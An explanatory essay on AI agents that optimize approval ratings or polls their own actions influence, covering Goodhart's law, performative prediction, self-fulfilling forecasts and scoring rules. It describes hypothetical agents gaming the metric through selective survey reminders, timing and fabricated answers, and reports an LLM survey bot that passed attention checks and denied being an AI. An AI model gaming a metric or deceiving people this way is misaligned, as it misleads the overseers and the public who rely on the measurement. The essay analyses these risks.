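# AI agents that optimize a social measurement their own actions change

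## The problem, and an example to follow through

Approval ratings, consumer sentiment indexes and audience scores summarize what a group of people think or feel. Organizations have long used them to judge politicians, policies and television programs. An AI agent, a software system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, can now optimize such a number. The difficulty is that its actions also reach the people whose views the number summarizes. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem under different names.

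### A city and its approval index

Suppose a city gives an AI agent control of its public messages and of some service decisions, such as which streets to repair next. Each week a survey firm asks 1,000 residents whether they approve of the city government, and the percentage who answer yes is the approval index. The city tells the agent to raise this index.

Opinion is what residents think or feel about the city government, and the reading is the number the survey reports for it. The two differ even when nobody interferes. With a random sample of 1,000 and approval near one half, chance alone can put the reading about three points too high or too low, so a rise of two points in one week may not reflect any change in opinion.

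Say the index starts at 52%. The agent moves a crew from drain cleaning to potholes and sends every household a message about it. Some residents drive over a smoother road and think better of the city. Others only read the message. A few live on a street where the drain has since blocked, and they think worse of the city. Friday's survey puts the index at 55%. The agent adds this result to its records, re-estimates which actions go with higher approval, and orders more pothole repairs and more messages about them.

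By the third week, the city's residents have changed. They now expect a pothole to be fixed within days, and they have stopped opening the messages. The agent's estimate came from residents who had experienced none of this, so the next reading is lower than the estimate implied. The agent refits its model to the new data, acts on the result, and changes the residents again. Retraining is the usual word for repeatedly refitting a model to data that its previous version produced. A prediction or policy is performative when it changes the data later used to judge it.

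Such a loop may or may not settle. Suppose the city also publishes a forecast of next week's index, and residents lean slightly toward whatever figure they see, so that the reading is 39 plus a quarter of the forecast. A forecast of 60 then produces a reading of 54. If the agent uses each reading as its next forecast, the next readings are 52.5 and about 52.1, and they keep approaching 52. A forecast of 52 produces a reading of exactly 52, so 52 is a fixed point, a value that the process returns unchanged. In the same sense, a model can be a fixed point of retraining if refitting it to the data it has produced gives back the same model. 52% isn't necessarily a good level of approval just because the process settles there. And if the reading changed by more than one point for each point of change in the forecast, the sequence would move away from its fixed point.

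### Three objectives

The city asked the agent for a higher number, but it could have given the agent other tasks involving the same residents, and the agent would then behave differently. Consider, for example, a decision about whether to repair an old sewer when the work would close a busy street for six weeks. Residents dislike closures now, but a year later most of them would be glad of the repair.

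Under a forecasting objective, the agent's score depends on how closely its published prediction matches the later reading. A fall to 45% doesn't lower the score if the agent predicted 45%. The closure affects the score only if it makes the reading harder to predict. An agent that also controls the decision could therefore raise its score by postponing the repair, because a month without the closure is easier to predict.

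A rating objective scores the agent on how highly people with their current views rate what it produces. For example, residents might give each announcement and decision a mark from one to five. If they would currently give postponement a four and closure a two, the agent postpones. Its announcements may gradually make people less patient with roadworks, and the agent will then adapt to the change in their ratings. But any change it causes in the public is a side effect, because the score doesn't reward the agent for causing it.

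The city's actual instruction is a level objective, meaning the score is how high the reading is, so a change in residents counts directly. The agent might well repair the sewer if its score includes weeks far enough ahead for the benefit to show up. If the score covers only the next month, postponing the repair looks better. It might also look better to spend a month persuading residents that closed streets are a sign of competent government, or to warn them of a ten-week closure so that six weeks comes as a relief.

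*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a predictive system can reduce its error. Learning is fitting the population as it stands, and steering is moving the population to a state that suits the system, for example by making people more predictable. The distinction applies equally well to an agent that pursues a high reading on a social measurement, but for that agent a favorable population is one that produces a high reading, whether or not it is predictable.

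This is why a result about forecasting need not hold for maximizing. In the arithmetic above, a forecaster that publishes 52 has a perfect score and no reason to change its forecast. An agent with a level objective, facing the same residents, would do better to publish 100, because that would raise the reading from 52 to 64, even though the forecast would be wrong by 36 points.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

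Numerical targets caused trouble long before AI agents. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each country tended to target the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a central banking blog, that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could account for part of the breakdown, but Goodhart found it remarkable that it seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

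At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people know is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact about what fails, which is a relationship between two quantities. In the city, high approval may have gone along with good services for years. That relationship is a reason to use the index as a target, but the agent's efforts to raise the index also put the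 relationship under pressure.

In a 1976 paper republished in a journal in 2011, the American psychologist Campbell (2011) reached a similar view from evaluating social programs. The more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two laws, and they are worth separating because an indicator can become misleading without harming the activity it measures. Both problems appear in one of his examples. Some police departments had to show a high clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell drew on, believed that many of the confessions were false. This practice made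 the clearance rate misleading and sentencing unjust.

Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he anticipated something close to the city's index. He expected several things to happen if local governments used opinion surveys to evaluate their services and residents knew it: campaigns to make respondents answer in a particular way, efforts comparable to ballot-box stuffing, exaggerated complaints, and conformity with earlier published results. He had in mind pressure from political organizations and residents. In the city, the party with the strongest reason to apply that pressure also runs the messages and some of the services.

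Recent work has tried to state these sayings mathematically. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the discrepancy between a measure and the goal it stands for. If discrepancies follow a bell curve, the law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme discrepancies are more common than that, pushing hard on the measure can damage the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the usual assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. This makes sense for a case like the city's, where one agent influences both opinion and the way the survey captures it. They find that when extremes are rare in both the goal and the discrepancy, dependence doesn't change the kind of effect. When extremes are common in the discrepancy, they construct an example in which optimizing the measure goes too far. So the amount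 of harm depends on facts about the measure that a city would rarely know.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a formula to honestly reported historical data, then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their data at a cost. In the simplest case, the formula gives weight *b* to some characteristic, and misreporting it by *a* costs a person *ca*²/2. The person gains *ba* from the misreport, so the best choice is *a* = *b*/*c*, and the prediction ends up too high by *b*²/*c*. If a city predicted road damage from the number of complaints, residents would file extra complaints even though the roads were no worse, and they would file more if the formula gave complaints more weight. Because the statistician in the model knows the cost, she can calculate the error in advance and subtract it.

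The approval problem differs from Hennessy and Goodhart's model in two ways. In their model, people disguise themselves but the outcome the statistician wants to predict stays the same, whereas the city's agent can change the outcome because its messages act on opinion. Their model also has only one historical group and one later group, while the city's agent takes its next round of data from the public it has just altered. When central banks found that a relationship had failed, they could stop using it. An agent that refits every week replaces the failed relationship with a new one, based on data from people it has changed.

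### Predictions that change what they predict

The oldest part of the theory concerns forecasts. In a 1928 book, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, his reason was that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome. Among his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty, in which each man's best choice of railway station depends on what he thinks the other expects. Morgenstern's observation was right, but his conclusion went too far, since the forecast of 52% above influences residents and still comes true.

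The subject's best-known phrase comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton points out that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He reserved the term for a definition of the situation that is false at first and becomes true through the behavior it provokes. He also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that the predicted event does not happen. Merton warned that the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. The same problem can arise in the city. If the agent's model rates one district as impossible to please, and the agent therefore cuts services there, the district's falling approval will seem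 to confirm the model.

A third line of thought came from Robert Lucas in 1976. Economists at the time used past data to estimate how people responded to things like inflation, then used the estimates to compare policies. Lucas objected that the estimates reflected what people had chosen to do under the old policy. For example, producers may supply more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake general inflation for demand for their own goods. If a government makes inflation permanently higher, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this Lucas critique and is somewhat broader, because it also covers authorities who change their own conduct so that they can claim to have met the target. Lucas thought his objection mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting but was fundamental for choosing policies. This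 difference is an early sign that the forecasting and level objectives need separate treatment.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020 in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, revised 2021). Standard learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. The paper replaces that source with a distribution map, a rule that gives the population data that would result from deploying each possible model. For instance, if a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. One can then ask when retraining settles on a stable point, a model that is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. The basic version assumes that deploying the same model always yields the same data, whatever came before. That assumption does not hold for the city, because residents who have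 already had thirty messages about potholes will not react to another as they did to the first.

Such loops already operate at scale. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a video platform that ranks clips by predicted watch time. The clips with the highest predictions go at the top, where people are more likely to watch them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, identifies shops' product recommendations as another common case. Chatbots also learn from their users' ratings. In May 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training of a new ChatGPT model, one of several changes that it thought might have made the model too eager to please. Automated advertising campaigns test several versions of a message and shift spending to whichever draws the most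 responses, from an audience that has already seen the earlier versions.

The strength of the effect has to be established with evidence in each case. The Max Planck researchers describe a study of Wisconsin's public schools, which use risk scores to identify pupils at risk early. If the system worked, teachers would step in and the predictions of bad outcomes would turn out wrong. The scores were highly accurate, and the study found that the system had no effect.

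## Changing opinion and changing only the number

In the first week of the city's experiment, the approval index rose from 52% to 55%. An agent can raise the index by improving the services residents are judging, which is what the city would like to believe happened. It can also persuade residents to think better of the same services. Or it can leave services and opinion alone and change how the survey produces its number, by affecting who answers, what the form asks or which answers count. "Instrument" will mean that whole procedure, from choosing residents to publishing the percentage.

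A level objective rewards improvement, persuasion and changes to the instrument equally, because it scores only the reading. An agent that tries many actions and keeps those followed by a higher reading will keep a survey reminder aimed at likely approvers just as it keeps a pothole repair, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. By Goodhart's law, the link between approval and good services tends to weaken when approval is optimized. It can fail between services and opinion or between opinion and the reading.

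### Cases near the boundary

Suppose the agent finishes a real repair program and announces it on Thursday evening, just before Friday's survey. Approval was 50%. The repairs add two points that last, and the announcement adds three more that fade after two days. Friday's reading is 55%, although average approval over the week is about 52.9%. The reading is accurate, since 55% of residents do approve on Friday. The announcement is honest persuasion because it tells people something true. The timing exploits the survey only if the city takes Friday's figure to represent the whole week, so whether it counts as exploitation depends on what the city wants the index to represent.

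Reminding only satisfied residents is easier to classify. Suppose the survey firm approaches 10,000 people, half of whom approve of the city government, and 10% of each group respond. The firm receives 500 approvals and 500 disapprovals. The agent then sends reminders to residents who recently gave the city's app a good rating, and the response rate among approvers rises to 12%. The firm now receives 600 approvals among 1,100 answers, so measured approval rises from 50% to 54.5%, although nobody has changed their mind and every answer is honest. To get the same rise by changing opinion in a city of 200,000 adults, the agent would have to win over about 9,000 people, whereas the reminders only had to produce 100 extra replies.

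Even selective reminders can make a reading more accurate. If only 8% of approvers had responded, the reading would have been 44.4%, and reminders that raised their response rate to 10% would have corrected it to 50%. A city could defend the reminders on those grounds, but an agent with a level objective would have no reason to stop at 10%.

The order of the questions is the hardest of these cases to classify. Suppose a phone survey asks about pothole repairs first and general approval second. A resident may then answer the approval question with a repaired road still in mind. If the effect disappears when she hangs up, only the number has changed. But if the first question told her about repairs she hadn't heard of, her opinion has changed too. Even then, opinion has changed only among the people surveyed, so the result still misrepresents everyone else.

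### Reflexive measurement

In *Reflexive Measurement*, the philosopher James Michelson (2022) calls a measurement reflexive if it can causally affect either the phenomenon under investigation or the process that generates the data. He takes the distinction between phenomena and data from the philosopher James Woodward. Phenomena are fairly stable features of the world, and data are evidence for claims about them. In the city, opinion is the phenomenon and the survey answers are the data.

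His examples are mostly thought experiments. In one, a sociologist who wants to know what people around the world think of New York flies them there for the interview, and the trip changes their opinions. By contrast, a telephone survey might ask people whether they are undocumented immigrants. The caller could be from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a US agency that deports such people, or could be a lawyer offering free help with naturalization. Even if the question is identical, the two callers will get different answers, although the number of undocumented immigrants is the same.

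Michelson also compares two questions about approval of George W. Bush's presidency. One asks for an opinion directly, while the other first tells respondents that Bush invaded Iraq and that more than half a million Iraqi civilians died. He treats the second question as a possible change in the phenomenon being measured, since respondents may learn something that alters their view. The survey firm then can't repeat the measurement under the same conditions, because those people already know what the question told them. By this reasoning, a leading question can count as persuasion even though it is part of the survey instrument.

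Michelson (2023), in a later version of *Reflexive Measurement*, adds the requirement that the people under study have some awareness of the study or of the institution behind it. If a researcher counting cars keeps stepping on the cable that powers the stoplight, she alters the traffic, but the measurement isn't reflexive because the drivers aren't reacting to her research. His real-world example is the 2020 US census, before which President Trump had repeatedly raised the possibility of a citizenship question. Michelson calculates that the number of Hispanic people who did not complete the census more than tripled compared with 2010. He thinks the president's remarks likely contributed to the increase, but the comparison alone can't establish by how much.

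The usual remedy for a biased survey is to estimate the error and subtract it. Michelson objects that this works only if the instrument shifts everyone's answers in the same way, whereas a reflexive measurement may remove whole groups from the sample. The reminder example shows a milder version of this problem, since raising approvers' response rate from 10% to 12% adds 4.5 points to measured approval when true approval is 50%, but only 2.8 points when it is 80%. The city would therefore need to know true approval, the very thing it is trying to measure, to calculate the correction.

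Michelson's account only partly fits the city. He is concerned with respondents who react to being studied, while the city has an agent that optimizes for a particular result and can act on residents or on the instrument. Wholly fabricated answers don't meet his awareness condition because they have no respondents.

### How a maximizer divides its effort

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of a rise in the reading would be genuine. Let *a* be the agent's effort on changing opinion and *b* its effort on changing only the reading. Each unit of *a* adds *k* points to the reading, and each unit of *b* adds *g* points, so the total gain is *ka* + *gb*. The penalty for effort, in the same units, is (*a*² + *b*²)/2, so each further unit of effort adds more to the penalty than the one before.

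The agent maximizes *ka* + *gb* − (*a*² + *b*²)/2. A little more *a* brings in *k* and costs *a*, so the agent keeps adding effort until *a* = *k*. In the same way, *b* = *g*. Opinion then contributes *k*² points to the reading and the instrument contributes *g*². The genuine share of the gain is

*k*² / (*k*² + *g*²).

With *k* = 1 and *g* = 2, the reading rises by five points, of which one point (20%) comes from a genuine change in opinion. If the survey firm makes the instrument harder to influence and *g* falls to 0.5, the reading rises by only 1.25 points, but one point still comes from opinion, so the genuine share is 80%. The squares appear because a higher return makes each unit of effort achieve more and also leads the agent to put in more units.

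The model assumes that the effects simply add up, that the agent knows both returns, and that changing the number has no effect on opinion. It includes no penalty for getting caught and no later weeks. The most important assumption here is that working on either opinion or the number makes the other neither harder nor easier to change. Because of this, the agent works equally hard on opinion whatever the value of *g*, and a vulnerable survey misleads the city without making services any worse.

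Now suppose the agent has a fixed budget, just enough to choose *a* = 1 when it spends nothing on the instrument. With *g* = 2, the genuine share is still 20%, but the genuine gain falls from 1 point to about 0.45 because the agent moves effort from opinion to the instrument. The two versions of the model correspond to Campbell's two harms, a misleading indicator and damage to the activity itself. If budget use rose in proportion to effort, the agent would spend the whole budget on whichever kind of effort raised the measured number more per unit of budget.

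"Genuine" change here also includes change produced by persuasion. Suppose repairs return 0.6 points per unit of effort and messages return 0.8, each with a separate cost of the same form. Together they contribute 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 point, as before. With *g* = 2, repairs account for only about 7% of the total rise. If protecting the survey reduces *g* to 0.5, their share rises to 29%, but messages still contribute more, so the protection does not lead the agent to favor road repairs over publicity.

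### Survey answers written by AI

The size of *g* for a real survey depends partly on how easily someone can insert false answers. If 50 of the city's 1,000 responses are fabricated approvals and the other 950 split evenly, measured approval is 52.5%.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent to test how well survey defenses work. The program ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model and received a random persona with an age, income, education and home state. It kept its earlier answers in memory and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It usually declined tasks that would have exposed unusual ability, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

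Westwood then added an instruction to favor one political party. The program still reported its persona's own party affiliation, but its approval of President Trump went from 34% to 98.3% under the pro-Republican instruction and to 0% under the pro-Democratic one. He calculated that between 10 and 52 of these responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. The numbers are small partly because the race was close. An attacker would also need accounts on the survey panel, and the panel would have to select them. Westwood thinks surveys with open enrollment are the most exposed and those that draw telephone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune.

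In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's result is narrower than his title suggests. They distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them a link, and agents that remain in a commercial panel without human help. In their view, Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey but did not test whether it could get past a panel's checks on accounts, devices and behavior over time. They also object that he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. For an approval index, help with wording matters least, because the answer is a single click.

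Estimates of how common AI respondents are vary with the test and the supplier. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers suspected older scripted bots, because the flagged answers were poor and chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Westwood replied that outsiders couldn't check the result because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

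The best measurements come from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to AI agents, and to respondents from seven online platforms. The in-person results showed that many people fail some of the tests, so the researchers kept five that people rarely failed and simple commercial agents often did. These used typing patterns, tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and the results of a standard bot check.

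| Who or what took the survey | Failed at least one of the tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with fuller instructions and human help | 66.7% |
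| Six custom agents whose designers didn't know the tests | 100% |
| One custom agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% (four tests) |

Failure doesn't prove that an AI answered, since a person at home may paste text or look something up. The difference between Prolific's rate and the in-person rate was not statistically significant. But there were enough failures to distort a result. Respondents who failed rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, averaging 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk average was well above the in-person average, but after the researchers removed the flagged responses, the remaining difference was not significant.

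The agent built with full knowledge of the tests took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while a participant earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money from surveys. That is reassuring about fraud for pay, but much less so about an agent with a level objective, whose goal is a higher reading rather than the payment. At $6.23 each, the 50 fabricated approvals in the city's survey would cost about $310. The agent would still need accounts that the panel accepts, although the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

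Detection works best against careless fraud. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that received 32 responses in three weeks, before the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. That jump is easy to notice, but 50 extra approvals among 1,000 answers could look like ordinary weekly variation. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found copying and pasting to be a relatively reliable sign of AI use, but people have no need to paste an answer to an approval question. In the same experiments, AI agents that operate a web browser often identified themselves and refused to answer surveys meant for people. This behavior depends on the agent and its instructions. Westwood's program gave the human answer every time a question asked it to reveal whether it was human.

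### Fake polls

Fabricating an entire poll requires no panel accounts. On October 20, 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its data on US election races. eNCA's *'Fake' pollsters hit US midterms* (2026) reports that The New York Times had included 15 Wedgewood polls in its tracker before removing them. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, explain how the polls passed the checks at their poll-aggregation site. They had asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people it named had worked in polling, and reviewed its description of its methods. Wedgewood later sent them raw survey data, which was also fraudulent. Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, reports that Wedgewood had also answered the Times's questions about its staff, sampling and funding.

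The same two organizations had kept out another fake pollster, Median Strategies, which published at least three invented polls in August. ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports that they excluded Median because it left out basic information and didn't reply to questions. The campaign of Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass still promoted one of the polls as evidence that she was gaining momentum. The organizations' checks could establish whether a pollster was cooperative, but not whether it had surveyed anyone. Radcliffe acknowledged at the time that a firm with plausible answers might have got through, and Wedgewood's polls were already doing so.

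Invented figures can still have real effects. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that donations dried up and reporters pressed her to quit after a Wedgewood poll put her support in single digits. Her account can't separate the poll's effect from everything else happening in the race. The figures also spread through AI systems. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) examined about 152,000 answers from chatbots and search services and found 869 that quoted Wedgewood's numbers, covering 15 of 63 races. Most cited poll aggregators, and none cited Wedgewood's own site. An agent that gathers published opinion figures could likewise pick up a fabricated one from a normally trustworthy source.

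Both organizations described their polls as experiments, and there is no sign in either case that an AI agent acted alone. In an older case, the motive may have been financial. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. Harry Enten, a political writer who investigated the group, told Michigan Public (2017) that he couldn't find a real person in charge and that he thought the creators were involved in betting markets. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* reports that on PredictIt, a political betting site, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. A statement on the group's behalf denied that it had meant to move the market.

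Kid Rock shared the results, and soon afterwards he said he would take a "hard look" at running for the Senate. A former governor of New York endorsed him. It isn't clear how much the poll influenced either event. If it did, the effort model's assumption that *b* moves only the instrument was wrong in this case, because a poll with no respondents had begun to change the race it supposedly measured.

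## Can a published forecast of opinion come true?

The forecast of 52% influenced the city's residents and still came true, but that example assumed, for simplicity, that their response to the forecast was linear. To see how far the result generalizes, suppose the agent aims only to forecast accurately and controls only the figure it publishes.

Morgenstern doubted economic forecasting partly because of an infinite regress. If forecasters adjust a forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast. That calls for another adjustment, and so on.

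### The argument of 1954

Two papers answered this worry in 1954. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, wrote about elections in which voters have seen a forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about the price of a commodity when suppliers base their plans on a published price forecast. As Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains, both papers rely on the same mathematics. Let *p* be the published forecast and *R*(*p*) the outcome that follows it. The argument has three premises:

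1. Each forecast leads to a definite outcome *R*(*p*), which a well-informed observer could work out in private.
2. The forecast and the outcome both lie within the same limits. A vote share, for example, is always between 0 and 100%.
3. *R* is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount.

It follows that at least one forecast *p*\* confirms itself, so that *R*(*p*\*) = *p*\*.

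When the forecast is a single number *p*, the proof uses the gap between outcome and forecast, *R*(*p*) − *p*. At a forecast of 0% the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so the gap is positive or zero. At 100% the outcome can't be higher, so the gap is negative or zero. Since the gap varies continuously with *p*, it must equal zero for some forecast, so that forecast comes true. With several candidates, the forecast is a list of vote shares, and the same conclusion follows from a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. If a continuous rule turns every possible list of shares into a list of shares, it leaves at least one list unchanged.

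Continuity and boundedness are sufficient but not necessary, so a self-confirming forecast may exist even when the public's response has jumps. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the public's reaction "can conceptually be known and taken into account". They thought the main difficulty was whether anyone could predict social events correctly even in private.

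The forecaster's job is probably harder than this suggests. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If residents trust the city less this month than last, the self-confirming figure changes too. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

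Palacio-Vera also finds that a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, if everyone believes the forecast and does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run.

### An election with a published forecast

Suppose a candidate gets 48% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to her share because some voters like to back a winner. If the forecast is *p*, her share is *v* = 0.48 + 0.3(*p* − 0.5). The forecast comes true when *v* equals *p*, which gives 0.7*p* = 0.33, or a forecast of about 47.1%. The 0.3 is only for illustration, and measuring real bandwagon effects requires experiments.

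The infinite regress does not prevent an accurate forecast here. A forecast of 50% is two points too high. Lowering it by two points reduces the candidate's support by another 0.6 points, lowering it by that 0.6 reduces support by another 0.18, and so on. The corrections add up to 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.9 points, which again gives a forecast of 47.1%. Rochberg suggested treating such chains of reactions as power series, in which infinitely many terms can have a finite sum. His example was a president who predicts a fall in the stock market. Some investors sell because they believe him, others sell because they expect those investors to sell, and so on.

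But a self-confirming forecast can exist even when each correction is larger than the last. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the 1954 theorem as describing a series of failed forecasts that gradually becomes accurate. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. Suppose that, near 50%, each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points, so that *v* = 0.48 − 1.5(*p* − 0.5). A forecaster who starts at 50% and always publishes the previous result will miss by 2, 3, 4.5 and then 6.75 points. Yet a forecast of 49.2% would have been right the first time. Whether repeated adjustment reaches that figure is a separate question, covered by the theory of retraining.

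A milder underdog effect, with −0.3 in place of −1.5, gives a self-confirming forecast of 48.5%. Each of these straight-line responses has exactly one self-confirming forecast, but an S-shaped response can have more. One example is *v* = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(3(*p* − 0.5)), where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. Near 50%, an extra point in the forecast adds about 1.5 points to the vote, but near 0% or 100% it adds much less. Forecasts of about 7%, 50% and 93% would all come true, so the same voters could produce a tie or a landslide for either side, depending on which one was published.

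### Votes are whole numbers

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society. He thought Simon's proof was redundant, since some public election forecasts had already come true.

The cosmologist John Barrow also criticized Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf answered in a review of the book, *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998), that Simon only meant to show that publishing polls and polling accurately are logically consistent. Barrow replied in a letter that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

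Barrow is right about the theorem, but using whole numbers alone causes little error. Suppose there are 200,000 voters, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine votes. The result is at or above a forecast of zero, and at or below a forecast of 200,000. So there must be two neighboring forecasts where the result is at or above the lower one when that is published, and at or below the higher one when that is published. The errors of these two forecasts add up to at most ten votes, so one of them is off by at most five. That is too small to notice in a forecast rounded to a tenth of a percent, which is 200 votes.

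Large jumps are a more serious problem. Suppose newspapers report only whether the forecast puts the candidate ahead. If the forecast is above 50%, her supporters become complacent and she gets 49%. Otherwise they make an effort and she gets 51%. No forecast comes true, and even the best one misses by a point.

Aubert's other objections are weaker. Whether voters respond continuously is a factual question, as Aubert says, but Simon was answering the claim that correct public prediction is impossible, so he only had to show a coherent way it could happen. Past correct forecasts don't make the proof redundant, because voters may have ignored them.

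### Which forecast gets the best score?

In the S-shaped election, all three self-confirming forecasts have zero error when scored against a full count of the votes, so a forecaster scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer one. If the forecasts are instead scored against a survey of 1,000 people, as with the city's index, sampling error also affects the score. The survey result typically differs from the true share by about 1.6 points when that share is 50%, but by only 0.8 points when it is 7% or 93%. This gives the forecaster a small incentive to forecast a landslide.

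The incentive is much stronger when the forecast is a probability for a single event. Let *y* be 1 if a randomly chosen voter supports the candidate and 0 if not, and let the forecaster lose (*y* − *p*)². The expected loss is

(*p* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*).

The term (*p* − *v*)² is the forecaster's error about the share, and *v*(1 − *v*) measures how unpredictable an individual voter is, which is greatest when *v* is 50%. If the forecaster can't affect *v*, the best choice is *p* = *v*. A scoring rule is called proper when no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper when every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and a 1956 paper by McCarthy states this assumption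 explicitly. If the forecast can affect *v*, the forecaster can also lower the expected loss by making voters more predictable.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the event they forecast, and proposes a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast would confirm itself but another scores better. This can happen even when the public's response dampens every change in the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the response varies, the best-scoring forecast almost never confirms itself unless it is at the edge of the possible range.

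The election shows why. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

*p* − *v* = *s*(*p* − 0.5),

where *s* is the number of points the vote moves for each point in the forecast. The best-scoring forecast is therefore wrong unless *s* is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%. If the loss keeps falling all the way to 0% or 100%, the forecaster publishes that extreme figure.

| Response of the vote to the forecast | Self-confirming forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting vote |
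|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, 0.3 | 47.1% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Underdog, −0.3 | 48.5% | 48.8% | 48.4% |
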